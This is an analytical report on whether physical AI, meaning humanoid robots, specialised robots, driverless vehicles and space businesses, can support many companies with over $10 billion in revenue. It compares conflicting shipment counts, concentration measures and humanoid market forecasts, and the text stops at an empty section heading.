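# Whether physical AI in robotics, humanoids and space can support many large companies at once

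## What would count as many large companies

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that controls machines which sense and act in the physical world, such as warehouse robots that find and lift boxes, or self-driving cars. Factories have had robot arms for decades, but conventional automation repeats steps that engineers fixed in advance, while the newer systems have to interpret changing surroundings and adjust. According to IBM, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, usually gets the credit for popularising the term. In January 2026, he predicted a future with "a billion robots".

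*Physical AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (VerWey, 2026), cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of $5 trillion by 2050 for humanoids alone. Nearly all of that could go to one company, or several hundred could share it. To judge whether physical AI and space can support many large companies at once, we first have to define what belongs in these markets, what makes a company large and how many companies count as many.

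### What belongs in physical AI

The products fall into four groups. Humanoids are roughly human-shaped robots, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Specialised robots do one kind of job, such as surgery or moving goods around a warehouse. Driverless vehicles and drones travel without a person at the controls. Space systems include rockets, satellites and robots that work in orbit.

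Space fits the definition less neatly than the other groups. Some of its machines do sense and act by themselves. The rocket and satellite company SpaceX reports in its prospectus, the *S-1/A*, that its Starlink satellites made more than 1,000 automated manoeuvres a day in 2025 to avoid collisions. But customers are mostly paying for transport or an internet connection, whatever software steers the hardware, so it is safer to count space revenue alongside physical AI than to call all of it physical AI.

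Researchers disagree on what counts as physical AI. The Physical Intelligence Team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in a monograph also called *Physical AI*, acknowledges that the field has no settled definition and proposes one. Under it, a system qualifies if it perceives physical conditions, keeps some representation of how its actions would change them, intervenes through a physical interface and corrects itself from the results. A traffic-management system that estimates congestion, changes signal timings and checks the resulting flow would qualify even without a robot's body, but a simulator alone would not, because it has no physical effect. The survey *Aligning Perception, Reasoning, Modeling and Interaction* (2025) also includes software that only reasons about physics or predicts what will happen next. IDC, a market-research firm, counts some intelligent buildings in its *Physical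 AI* (2026) but warns that a robot arm may not qualify, since it can just repeat a programmed motion. The related term "embodied AI" usually means AI that works through a physical device, and *Embodied AI in Action* (2026) gives driverless cars, warehouse robots and inspection drones as examples.

Definitions of "robot" also vary. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics*, leaves military robots, self-driving passenger vehicles and most drones out of its statistics, and puts orbital robots in a catch-all category. It assigns passenger vehicles to the car industry, which it does not represent. *What is a robot*, from euRobotics, counts driverless cars as robots. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), excludes self-driving vehicles, drones and watercraft because it expects governments to regulate them separately. When a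 wheeled platform carries a robot arm, the federation counts the machine as two robots, with the platform as a service robot and the arm as an industrial robot.

Estimates of the market's size depend heavily on these boundaries. Polaris Market Research, in *Physical AI Market to Reach USD 27.74 Billion by 2034* (2026), attributes 56 per cent of demand in 2025 to carmakers, so a definition without vehicles would remove more than half of its market. Six weeks later Fortune Business Insights, in *Physical AI Market* (2026), advertised a "USD 294.07 Billion Race" under the same market name, more than ten times the Polaris figure. Company accounts are little help, since NVIDIA reports robotics and automotive revenue in one segment with personal computers, game consoles and mobile-network base stations. VerWey writes that figures for the "AI robotics" market lack "definitional clarity", a criticism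 that applies at least as well to physical AI. The four groups above include driverless cars, which the federation would leave out, and exclude buildings and traffic lights, which IDC or the Shanghai team might include.

### Sales, addressable markets, profit and valuation

Market size is what buyers spend on a product in a year. An addressable market is what they might spend if the product won every use it could serve. Reuters, in *Exclusive-SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* (2026), describes it as the maximum revenue possible. Profit is what a firm has left after its costs. A valuation is the price investors put on the whole firm, often inferred from what someone just paid for a small part of it. People quote all four in dollars, often in the same paragraph, so they are easy to confuse.

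A hypothetical humanoid maker sells 400 robots in a year at $50,000 each, for $20 million in revenue, and spends $300 million. Investors then pay $500 million for 5% of the company, which values it at $10 billion, or 500 times its revenue, in a year when it lost $280 million. The founder may add that the world spends $2 trillion a year on the kinds of work the robot could one day do. None of this is dishonest, and the investors may turn out to be right, but customers spent only $20 million on the company's robots that year.

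SpaceX is a real and much larger example. In its filing to sell shares to the public, the company claimed an addressable market of $28.5 trillion. Lichtenberg (2026), in *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, compares that figure to the annual output of the United States. Before the listing, a Reuters report in the Oman Observer put the expected valuation at about $1.75 trillion, roughly 94 times the company's 2025 revenue. The breakdown below combines results from the prospectus with the market estimates Lichtenberg reports.

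| SpaceX business | Revenue, 2025 | Operating profit or loss, 2025 | Claimed addressable market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space (launches and spacecraft) | $4.1 billion | –$0.7 billion | $370 billion |
| Connectivity (mainly Starlink internet) | $11.4 billion | $4.4 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| AI (computing, the Grok chatbot, the X network) | $3.2 billion | –$6.4 billion | $26.5 trillion |
| Whole company | $18.7 billion | –$2.6 billion | $28.5 trillion |

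The business with by far the largest claimed market had the smallest revenue and the largest loss. Most of that claimed market, $22.7 trillion, is for AI applications in businesses, which have little to do with rockets or robots. SpaceX cautions investors against giving such estimates "undue weight".

### A test for "many" and "large"

A company counts as large if it is independent, has annual revenue of at least $10 billion from physical AI or space, and can cover its costs over time. Ten or more such companies at once count as many.

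Independence means that a parent and its subsidiaries count as one company. SpaceX and the AI developer xAI were separate until SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so they now count as one. Only revenue from the relevant markets counts, so a huge firm does not qualify if its robot division is small. Parekh (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, puts Nvidia's annual revenue from robots, cars and drones at about $10 billion, out of roughly $303 billion in total. By that estimate, Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world, is right at the threshold.

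Whether a company covers its costs over time is harder to judge from a single year's accounts, because it doesn't need to make a profit every year. SpaceX had an operating loss of $2.6 billion in 2025 after spending $3 billion on research and development for Starship, its next rocket, and a company may reasonably lose money while it builds something that will earn for a decade. But customers must eventually pay for the running costs, factories, research and capital, so a firm that needs new investors every year to stay open fails this test, however much it sells.

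The threshold of ten firms with $10 billion each in annual sales uses round numbers with no special basis in economics, but it implies a minimum market size. If all ten sell finished machines or services to final buyers, those buyers must spend at least $100 billion a year, and more if smaller firms also make sales. The minimum is somewhat lower if some of the ten are suppliers, because the price of a robot already includes the chips inside it. VerWey reports estimates of $20 billion to $23 billion for the AI robotics market in 2025, which is enough for at most two sellers at $10 billion each.

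If a large company is one with at least $1 billion in annual sales, the same market could hold twenty. Physical AI would then only need to sustain many specialists, which is much more likely. At a threshold of $50 billion, ten large companies would need combined sales of at least half a trillion dollars. SpaceX's total sales in 2025 were little more than a third of the $50 billion threshold. People who disagree about whether physical AI will support "lots of big companies" may simply have different thresholds in mind.

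### How economists measure concentration

The combined share of the four largest firms is the simplest measure of how evenly large companies share a market, which a count of them does not show. Suppose buyers spend $100 billion a year on some type of robot. The four largest makers have 30, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of sales, and ten small makers have 2.5 per cent each. The top-four share is 75 per cent.

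The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of every firm in a market, so a monopoly scores 10,000. In the same market, the four leaders contribute 900, 400, 225 and 100, and the ten small makers contribute 6.25 each, for a total of about 1,688. Because squaring gives big firms more weight, the small makers contribute less than 4 per cent of the index despite having a quarter of the sales. The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, describes markets between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and those above 1,800 as highly concentrated, following merger guidelines from 2023.

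Only four of the fourteen makers in this example reach $10 billion. If the market grew to $400 billion and the shares stayed the same, all fourteen would reach it, and neither measure of concentration would change. A market can therefore be quite concentrated and still pass the test if it is big enough. The shares might well change, though, because a bigger market can also push the leaders to spend more on research than small rivals can match.

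Ten firms with equal shares, the bare minimum, give an HHI of 1,000. If two of them merge, the index rises to 1,200, as the Minneapolis Fed shows in *A Widget Example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. The market is still only moderately concentrated by the Justice Department's standard, but with nine firms left it no longer meets the ten-firm minimum.

The department's *Guideline 1* explains that market shares have meaning only within a relevant market, roughly a set of products that buyers can substitute for one another. A hospital can't substitute a warehouse cart for a surgical robot, for example. An HHI for all of physical AI would combine products that never compete, so it would probably be low even if each market were highly concentrated. In the extreme case, ten monopolists in ten unrelated product markets could each earn $10 billion. Physical AI would then support many large companies,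 although customers in each market would have only one seller.

### Many firms or few

One view is that physical work is large and varied enough for many firms to grow side by side. In *Physical AI, part 1*, from the Bank of America Institute, Cook and Huskey (2026) see multi-trillion-dollar opportunities across robotics, driverless vehicles and drones. In *The jagged frontier gets a body*, Candelon and Asséo (2026) expect physical AI to spread "task by task", which would give specialists time to establish themselves. The limits of current robots support this view. VerWey finds that robots do best when engineers design and train them for one task, and that industrial robots which handle boxes and car parts well fail badly with soft, stretchy cloth. Buyers also have different priorities. According to IDC, factories care about uptime and precision, hospitals put regulation ahead of unit cost,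 and households worry about price and privacy. Governments may divide the market further. In July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission blocked new foreign-made humanoids and four-legged robots above roughly two kilograms unless they obtain a national security clearance. This rule could leave room for separate American and Chinese leaders in the same product.

The opposing position is that data, capital and scale will give most of the value to a few companies. VerWey describes a loop in which better models make robots more useful, useful robots attract investment, investment pays for more and better hardware, and the hardware collects data that improve the models. A firm that completes this loop first may be hard to catch. The variety of physical work does less to prevent concentration if one model can run many machines. *“需求量暴增近900%”，万亿元赛道大爆发*, a Chinese state television report (央视财经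 [CCTV Finance], 2026), shows a Beijing company whose robots for shop work, industrial carrying, tennis and street dance all run on the same underlying model. At another firm, 96 robots pool what they learn, so one machine's failure can improve the next. VerWey finds a handful of technology giants already dominant in robotics software, alongside some start-ups and older robotics firms. Concentration has gone further in space, where SpaceX says it has launched more than 80 per cent of the world's mass to orbit each year since 2023, though that figure measures weight and includes the company's own satellites, and its share of sales could be different.

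Both positions are compatible with a very large market, so evidence of growth alone isn't enough to choose between them. This report starts with what customers buy today, which shows how far the markets are from the $100 billion minimum. It then covers the long-range forecasts and checks them against whether robots can do the work for no more than people cost. A plausible market size allows an estimate of how many firms the market might hold, which depends on how many jobs one robot or one model can do and on whether manufacturing leaves only a few makers. The report then covers who keeps the profit, because a firm can sell many machines and pass most of the gain to its suppliers or customers. Space is covered separately after that because it has different customers and a dominant launch company. The final comparison is with the large AI companies, since their growth is the usual reason for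 expecting the same from machines.

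## Measuring what is sold today

Humanoids get most of the attention in physical AI, and several market-research firms now count them. According to ifeng's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026), IDC puts worldwide shipments at nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, and sales at over $740 million. At that pace, full-year sales would be about $1.5 billion, and the $100 billion minimum is more than sixty times that.

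### What the average price hides

Dividing $740 million by 25,000 robots gives an average price of about $29,600. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* that the average was around $37,000 a year earlier, and takes the drop to mean that humanoids are becoming more affordable.

IDC's figures for the whole of 2025 complicate that reading. CGTN (2026) reports them as around 18,000 robots and $440 million, or about $24,400 each. IDC's growth rates imply that some 4,700 of those robots, worth $175 million, shipped in the first half of the year. That leaves 13,300 robots and $265 million for the second half, an average of $20,000. The average therefore fell from $37,000 to $20,000 and then rose to $30,000 in about a year. IDC may have revised its older numbers, but a changing mix of models is the likelier explanation, since shipping many small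 robots lowers the average even if no maker cuts its prices.

Humanoid prices vary enormously. UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen, sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for 820 million yuan ($118 million), according to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026). That is about $109,000 each, while Koetsier has also covered a humanoid that costs $3,555. UBTECH's sales were equal to 6 per cent of IDC's total units for the year and 27 per cent of its total revenue. Revenue is a better starting point than unit counts for judging whether a company could reach $10 billion, because a $3,555 robot and a $109,000 robot each count as one unit.

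### Rival counts of the same half-year

At least five organisations have published totals for the first half of 2026, and the highest is more than twice the lowest. The two biggest makers are AgiBot, a Shanghai start-up, and Unitree, which also sells four-legged robots.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | AgiBot | Unitree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
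| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | over 8,600 | about 5,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000, Chinese makers only | – | – |
| Committee of 100 (Chinese industry body) | over 40,000, China only | – | – |

The Smart Analytics Global figures come from TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026), the alliance's figures from ChinaTechNews (2026), and the committee's figures from Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

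Disagreement over whether wheeled robots count as humanoids probably doesn't explain the differences. *Chinese vendors dominate humanoid robot market in 2025* (Tarre, 2026) describes IDC's definition as covering human-like or semi-human machines, typically with a torso, a head and two arms. The definition doesn't require legs, and IDC tracks wheeled humanoids as a category. Counterpoint Research (2026) also includes wheeled models, such as AgiBot's G series. Smart Analytics Global ranks the same five makers in the same order as Counterpoint, including Galbot, which sells wheeled robots.

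The gap between IDC and Counterpoint is mostly in the smaller makers. Without AgiBot and Unitree, IDC counts about 11,400 robots and Counterpoint fewer than 6,000. IDC notes that small, cheap humanoids for children's education and companionship have started to sell online in China. Excluding some of these as toys would lower a firm's total, but neither firm has confirmed that this explains the gap. Such rules can exclude many robots. UBTECH, for example, counts a robot as full-size only if it is over 160 centimetres tall and is neither a toy nor remote-controlled.

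The two Chinese industry totals are harder to assess because neither news report defines what was counted, and both organisations exist to promote the industry they are counting. They may have included smaller machines or counted robots when they left the production line. Counting production could inflate the totals, since companies can make many more robots than they deliver. Unitree made over 6,500 humanoids in 2025 and shipped over 5,500, according to BriefGlance's *Unitree Claims 5,500 Humanoid Robots Shipped, Igniting Market Race*. Orders can exceed deliveries by even more. IDC estimated cumulative orders at over 35,000 by the end of 2025, about twice that year's shipments.

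Counts for 2025 show a similar spread. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids, according to TechNode (2026), while Counterpoint counted 16,000 installed, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026). IDC's figure was 18,000, and the alliance's was nearly 20,000, according to CNMRA. IDC's count is higher than Counterpoint's in both years, and the alliance's is higher than IDC's, which suggests consistent differences in method more than random error. Growth rates are therefore most reliable when the figures for both years come from the same source. Counterpoint expects over 50,000 shipments in 2026, which is 210 per cent more than its own 2025 figure but 285 per cent more than Omdia's.

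In its newest count, Counterpoint adds more than 16,000 humanoids for the third quarter, bringing the nine-month total to over 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). The conclusion about size hardly changes whichever total is closest, because even 40,000 robots in half a year would bring in only $1.2 billion at IDC's average price.

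### Why China has both 78 and 95 per cent

Some reports of IDC's data give China 78 per cent of the humanoid market, and others give it 95 per cent. Both figures are correct. Koetsier explains that Chinese makers produced 95 per cent of the robots and customers in China bought about 78 per cent. Smart Analytics Global finds a similar gap, with over 97 per cent for Chinese makers and over 85 per cent for Chinese customers. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) says that China "shipped" the 19,000 robots that IDC counted as sold there, so a reader would naturally mistake 77.9 per cent for the Chinese makers' share.

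The two percentages together also imply that Chinese makers lead abroad. Of IDC's 25,000 robots, about 5,500 went to buyers outside China, while makers from other countries produced only about 1,250. Even if all of those were sold outside China, Chinese makers supplied the other 4,250 or so, more than three-quarters of the foreign market. Their lead therefore does not depend only on friendly buyers at home, although the American restrictions on new foreign-made humanoids could reduce it.

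### Who buys humanoids

By IDC's count, three groups of buyers took 69 per cent of humanoids in the first half of 2026, down from 83.8 per cent in 2025: research and education, performance and exhibition, and government data-collection centres. In those centres, people guide robots through tasks to record examples for training AI models. Counterpoint Research, using slightly different categories, found that over 60 per cent went to entertainment, performance, data production and research. Another 19 per cent went to service and guidance, such as helping customers in shops, while manufacturing took 13 per cent and warehouses and logistics 5 per cent.

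Smart Analytics Global appears to contradict both, since it assigns more than 70 per cent of shipments to "industrial and commercial" uses. Much of the difference may come from the word "commercial". A company that hires out dancing robots for events is a commercial customer, and AgiBot's small X2 robots are popular with such companies. Counterpoint's shares for factories, warehouses and service work total only 37 per cent, so a figure above 70 probably includes much entertainment use.

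Sales to these groups are weak evidence of a lasting market. A university lab may need a few humanoids to study but has no reason to buy a thousand. A data-collection centre buys robots because its backers expect later robots to be useful, so its purchases are not independent evidence that they will be. If the centres gather enough data, or governments stop funding them, their orders could end before factories are ready to order robots in their place. Demand for robot performances depends partly on novelty. Sales to rental companies are even weaker evidence, because a company that expects a busy year may buy robots that later sit in storage.

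Better evidence would be a customer who uses humanoids for ordinary work, pays the full price and then orders more. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) describes some early candidates, including a production line in Nanchang where AgiBot robots inspect tablets and ASDA stores where 100 of them guide shoppers. IDC's percentages imply that demand outside the three main groups grew from about 2,900 robots in all of 2025 to about 7,700 in the first half of 2026. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) attributes most of the market's growth in the third quarter to robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places. Theme parks can be good long-term customers, and entertainment is a large industry. But the price a park will pay for a robot that entertains visitors is little evidence of what a factory would pay for one that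 packs boxes, and most of the large forecasts depend on work like packing boxes.

### How concentrated the humanoid market is

By Counterpoint's count, AgiBot had 43 per cent of shipments and Unitree 31 per cent, for a combined 74 per cent. Galbot had about 5 per cent, UBTECH 4.4 and Leju Robotics 2.9. The squares of these five shares contribute about 2,863 points to the HHI. The remaining makers had roughly 14 per cent in total, and since none was larger than Leju, their squared shares add no more than about 40 points. The HHI was therefore between roughly 2,860 and 2,900, far above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

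The market is less concentrated in IDC's data. AgiBot had about 35 per cent and Unitree, with roughly 5,000 robots, had about 20 per cent, together 55 per cent. Those two shares contribute 1,625 points to the index. The total is about 1,880 if eight other firms split the remaining 45 per cent equally, and 1,670 if 45 firms have 1 per cent each, so the market could fall on either side of the 1,800 line. Much of the disagreement over shares has the same cause as the gap in total shipments, because leaving small makers out of a count raises the leaders' shares.

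The shares are also changing fast. AgiBot's fell from 43 per cent in the first half to 28.8 per cent in the third quarter, and UBTECH rose to third place, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, which cites Counterpoint. AgiBot's new share of a total of 16,000 is about 4,600 robots, slightly below its quarterly average in the first half. Its sales seem to have levelled off while its rivals' grew. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but it does show that the leaders' positions are not yet secure.

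Revenue gives another ranking. AgiBot took in nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half, its co-founder said in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). If all of that came from humanoids, AgiBot had about 40 per cent of IDC's total for the market's revenue. Unitree reported about 1.15 billion yuan ($170 million), according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), but only part of that came from humanoids.

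### Errors that inflate robot sales

One of the most common mistakes is to credit a company's entire revenue to one product. Unitree's 2025 revenue was nearly 1.7 billion yuan. Humanoids brought in only a little over 51 per cent of it, and four-legged robots were the other main product, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. Dividing the whole 1.7 billion yuan by 5,500 humanoids gives an average price of about $44,000, and dividing only the humanoid revenue gives about $23,000. The error is much worse for a carmaker such as Tesla, which is far larger than any robot start-up but shipped a few hundred humanoids at most in 2025, according to Omdia figures in Fortune (2026).

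Checking company accounts can reveal this kind of error. AgiBot's revenue in 2025, UBTECH's revenue from full-size humanoids and 51 per cent of Unitree's revenue add up to about 2.7 billion yuan, or nearly $400 million. That is nine-tenths of IDC's worldwide figure of $440 million, which leaves only around $7,500 for each of the roughly 6,000 robots from other makers. Some of those robots are cheap, but AgiBot also sells four-legged robots and runs a data business, so part of its revenue probably belongs in another category.

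Totals can also include prototypes and robots that a maker keeps for itself. Tesla plans to use the first Optimus humanoids from its production line to gather training data, according to an item in Yicai's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026). Those robots will count as production, but no customer will have bought them. AgiBot's shipments are close to its production, which suggests it kept few robots for itself. It had made 15,000 humanoids by June 2026, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). Omdia's count for 2025 and Counterpoint's for the first half of 2026 add up to about 14,900. IDC's figures give about 13,800, and the difference could be perhaps a thousand robots that AgiBot kept, had not yet sold or shipped before 2025.

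Sales to affiliates are harder to spot. A company's consolidated accounts exclude sales to subsidiaries it controls, but sales to a business it only partly owns can still appear as revenue. Symbotic, an American maker of warehouse robots, sells systems to GreenBox, a venture it owns jointly with the investment company SoftBank. An order from a part-owned venture is weaker evidence of demand than one from an unrelated buyer, though the GreenBox contracts are genuine and the venture may find plenty of customers for its warehouses.

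Adding markets together can count the same sales twice. If a maker buys $12,000 of motors and chips for a robot it sells for $30,000, the suppliers and the maker together report $42,000 in sales, although the robot's buyer spent only $30,000. Market categories can also overlap. IDC values China's market for AI-driven industrial robots at 5.74 billion yuan in 2025, of which 3.62 billion came from AI on ordinary industrial-robot bodies. The rest came from robots of other forms, which may well include humanoids in factories, so adding the full figure to humanoid sales would probably count some machines twice.

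China exported 11.32 billion yuan ($1.675 billion) of robots in the first quarter of 2026, according to customs data quoted by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). The figure appears just after a ranking of humanoid makers, so readers could mistake it for humanoid exports. The great majority of the robots exported must have been other kinds, because the total is more than twice what the world spent on humanoids in six months.

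### Specialised robots and the firms already above $10 billion

Industrial robots outsell humanoids many times over. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and has valued a year's installations at $16.7 billion. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, puts the country's annual production alone at 556,000, so the two sources probably don't count the same machines. The federation's figures imply an average price of about $31,000, close to the current average for a humanoid. That price excludes the software, fittings and engineering that make the robot useful, which often cost more than the robot itself.

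After more than half a century of growth, then, spending on industrial robots is enough for only one seller with $10 billion in revenue. Most of these robots are also conventional automation, not physical AI. Spending on those that clearly are physical AI is small, but it already exceeds spending on humanoids. In 2025, China's factories spent 3.62 billion yuan (about $520 million) on AI-driven robots with ordinary industrial bodies, more than the entire world spent on humanoids.

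Intuitive, the American company that makes the da Vinci surgical robot, is the clearest example of a large specialist. Its revenue reached about $10 billion in 2025, mostly from instruments and services for robots that hospitals already had. Humanoid makers have yet to demonstrate this kind of repeat spending. However, a surgeon controls the da Vinci's movements throughout an operation, so Intuitive might not belong in the physical AI market under a strict definition.

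Other well-known specialists are much smaller. Symbotic had revenue of about $2.2 billion in the year to September 2025. Anduril, an American maker of military drones and other autonomous weapons, said its revenue roughly doubled to about $1 billion in 2024. If that revenue doubled again in both 2025 and 2026, it would reach only about $4 billion.

On a generous count, three companies have already reached the threshold. Intuitive qualifies if surgeon-controlled robots are included. Nvidia is right at the threshold, and SpaceX is past it even without its AI business. The Chinese drone maker DJI could be a fourth, but it doesn't publish full accounts and also sells cameras.

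None of these companies makes its money from humanoids. AgiBot, the leader in that market, would need to increase its annual revenue about seventeenfold from its early 2026 pace to reach $10 billion. It is targeting more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) by 2027, according to Counterpoint Research. At today's average price, makers would have to sell about 3.4 million humanoids a year to reach the $100 billion minimum from humanoids alone.

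## Testing the long-range forecasts

Forecasts of revenue from humanoid robots in 2035 differ by a factor of fifty. The lowest, in Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026), is $15 billion from just over 700,000 robots. The highest, the optimistic scenario in Roland Berger's *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), is $750 billion from 30 million robots. How the forecasters got these numbers matters because a $15 billion market has room for one large company, while a $750 billion market could hold dozens.

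### Two ways to build a forecast

Some forecasters begin with what the world pays people to work:

annual revenue = workers × annual pay × share of the work robots take × robots' price as a share of that pay

Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, has used the first half of this formula. He multiplied a global workforce of about 4 billion by $10,000 and got $40 trillion, roughly a third of world output, Maliarenko reports for the news site Oninvest. That total is an addressable market, because it includes teachers and accountants as well as warehouse workers and isn't adjusted for how much of their work robots could do. The $50 trillion that Nvidia often quotes is also an addressable market. It is the size of the manufacturing and logistics industries, which Huang expects physical AI to transform. Much of the money in those industries pays for materials, fuel and buildings, which they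 would still need even if robots did all the work.

The result also depends heavily on the other two terms. If robots took 1 per cent of Jonas's $40 trillion of work at a quarter of the pay, their makers would earn $100 billion a year, the minimum for ten large companies. With 20 per cent of the work at half the pay, they would earn $4 trillion. The share of work is the weakest input, because general-purpose robots have barely started to take over jobs and there is little to measure. 龙, in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*, reports that about 40 per cent of executives Goldman Sachs surveyed expect general-purpose robots to automate at least a tenth of workflows within three to five years. Giving that answer doesn't commit an executive to buying robots.

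Most humanoid forecasts start from robots instead of wages:

future revenue = robots sold now × (1 + annual growth rate)^years × future price

The growth rate is the weakest input in these forecasts because any error in it compounds. Berg Insight, a market-research firm, expects annual humanoid sales to grow by 63.7 per cent a year, from 16,000 in 2026 to 26 million in 2040, according to AZoRobotics' *Annual Humanoid Robot Shipments to Reach 26 Million Units Worldwide By 2040* (2026). At that rate the increase would take fifteen years, but 2026 to 2040 is only fourteen, so the 16,000 is probably a figure for 2025. The 16,000 also matches Counterpoint's count for that year.

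From the same starting point, sales would reach 7 million robots in 2040 if they grew by 50 per cent a year, and 2.5 million if they grew by 40 per cent. Berg forecasts sales worth $554 billion, or about $21,300 per robot. At that price, the market would be worth about $149 billion with 50 per cent growth and $53 billion with 40 per cent. Few products have grown by 40 per cent a year for fifteen years, and even that growth would bring humanoid sales to only about half of the $100 billion minimum.

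Du and Isayama (2024) forecast in *Humanoid Robot*, a Goldman Sachs report, that makers would ship 1.4 million humanoids in 2035. To check this forecast, they calculated how many robots it would take to replace 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the workers in car factories and in dangerous jobs such as coal mining and disaster rescue. The results ranged from 1.1 million to about 3.4 million, which they took as support for the forecast.

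However, those figures are for jobs to fill, while the forecast is for sales in a single year. Once a robot fills a job, the employer doesn't need another until that robot wears out. Du and Isayama assume that robots last five years, so if one robot fills each job, 3.4 million jobs would eventually require only about 690,000 new robots a year. That is half of the sales they forecast, even with the highest replacement rate they tried.

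### The main forecasts compared

The forecasts in the table below all cover humanoids worldwide and start from the number of robots that customers will buy or use. Bank of America's figures come from Lichtenberg's *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (2026), Morgan Stanley's from CnTechPost's *Humanoid robots to consolidate China's export dominance, Morgan Stanley says* (2026), and IDC's from ifeng.

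| Forecaster | Published | Year forecast | Humanoids | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | September 2026 | 2030 | over 750,000 sold | – |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | 2030 | 890,000 sold | – |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 2030 | 1.2 million sold | – |
| Interact Analysis | May 2026 | 2035 | over 700,000 sold | $15 billion |
| Goldman Sachs | August 2026 | 2035 | 6.5 million sold | $138 billion |
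| Roland Berger, baseline | 2026 | 2035 | 10 million sold | $300 billion |
| Roland Berger, optimistic | 2026 | 2035 | 30 million sold | $750 billion |
| Berg Insight | September 2026 | 2040 | 26 million sold | $554 billion |
| Morgan Stanley | May 2026 | 2050 | 1 billion in use | $7.5 trillion |
| Bank of America | March 2026 | 2060 | 3 billion in use | – |

Barclays forecasts a market of $30 billion to $200 billion in 2035, according to iStart's *AI gets physical*. The bank puts the 2025 market at $2 billion to $3 billion, at least four times IDC's figure for that year, so it may be counting more than sales of finished robots.

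Forecasters who publish both units and revenue nearly agree on price. Interact Analysis, Goldman Sachs and Berg Insight all imply a little over $21,000 per robot, and Roland Berger implies $25,000 to $30,000. They therefore disagree about revenue almost entirely because they disagree about how many robots people will buy, and when. IDC expects more sales in 2030 than Interact Analysis expects in 2035. Interact Analysis doesn't expect the market to grow quickly until 2032, and only if AI lets robots work reliably on their own, regulation becomes clearer and the robots pay for themselves. Roland Berger's model relies partly on how quickly suppliers in other industries have increased production.

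Timing matters because most of the growth comes in the last few years of each forecast. 东方财富网's *高盛：具身智能行业或在2030—2035年迎商业化拐点* (2026) reports that Goldman expects factories and businesses to test humanoids from 2027 to 2029, with large-scale sales starting between 2030 and 2035. Its figures for 2030 and 2035 imply growth of about 49 per cent a year. If sales ran two years behind the forecast, they would reach about 2.9 million robots in 2035 instead of 6.5 million. At the same price, those robots would bring in roughly $62 billion, well below the minimum for ten large companies.

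The two banks that look furthest ahead disagree about who the customers will be. Morgan Stanley's *Humanoids* (2025) forecasts a billion robots by 2050, with about 90 per cent used by companies and only 80 million in homes. Bank of America expects 3 billion robots by 2060, with 62 per cent in homes. The extra decade may explain some of the difference, but a household robot has to be much cheaper and safer than one in a fenced-off part of a factory, and it saves no wages if its owner used to do the chores.

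Morgan Stanley's total for 2050 also depends on what it includes. In 2025 the bank forecast $5 trillion, but the summary on its page includes parts suppliers and repairs in that figure, while the text below treats them as additional. The newer total is $7.5 trillion for the same billion robots, which raises the forecast annual revenue per robot in use from $5,000 to $7,500. Higher prices, faster replacement or a broader definition could each explain the increase.

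### How far definitions move the total

Forecasts for physical AI as a whole vary even more than those for humanoids, partly because the field has no agreed definition. The consultancy Strategy&, in its *Physical AI*, expects a market of about €430 billion (roughly $500 billion) by 2030, including driverless vehicles, chips, software and data centres as well as robots. MarketsandMarkets' *Physical AI Market Size, Share & Forecast Report 2032* (2026) forecasts growth from $1.5 billion in 2026 to $15.24 billion in 2032. Its growth rate implies about $7 billion in 2030, roughly one-seventieth of the Strategy& figure.

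The two firms probably differ in which suppliers they count and how much of each machine's price they attribute to AI. Both include driverless vehicles, so those don't explain the gap. MarketsandMarkets' figure for 2026 is about what humanoid makers alone are on course to sell this year, which leaves almost nothing for driverless cars, drones and every other robot. The FAQ on the same page puts the market in 2032 at $734 billion, 48 times the headline figure. Either at least one of the two figures is wrong, or they cover different markets.

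The Strategy& breakdown shows more clearly how much a forecast depends on what it counts as physical AI. Excluding driverless vehicles, which account for €171 billion, would cut Strategy&'s total by 40 per cent, to about €260 billion.

### From units to revenue

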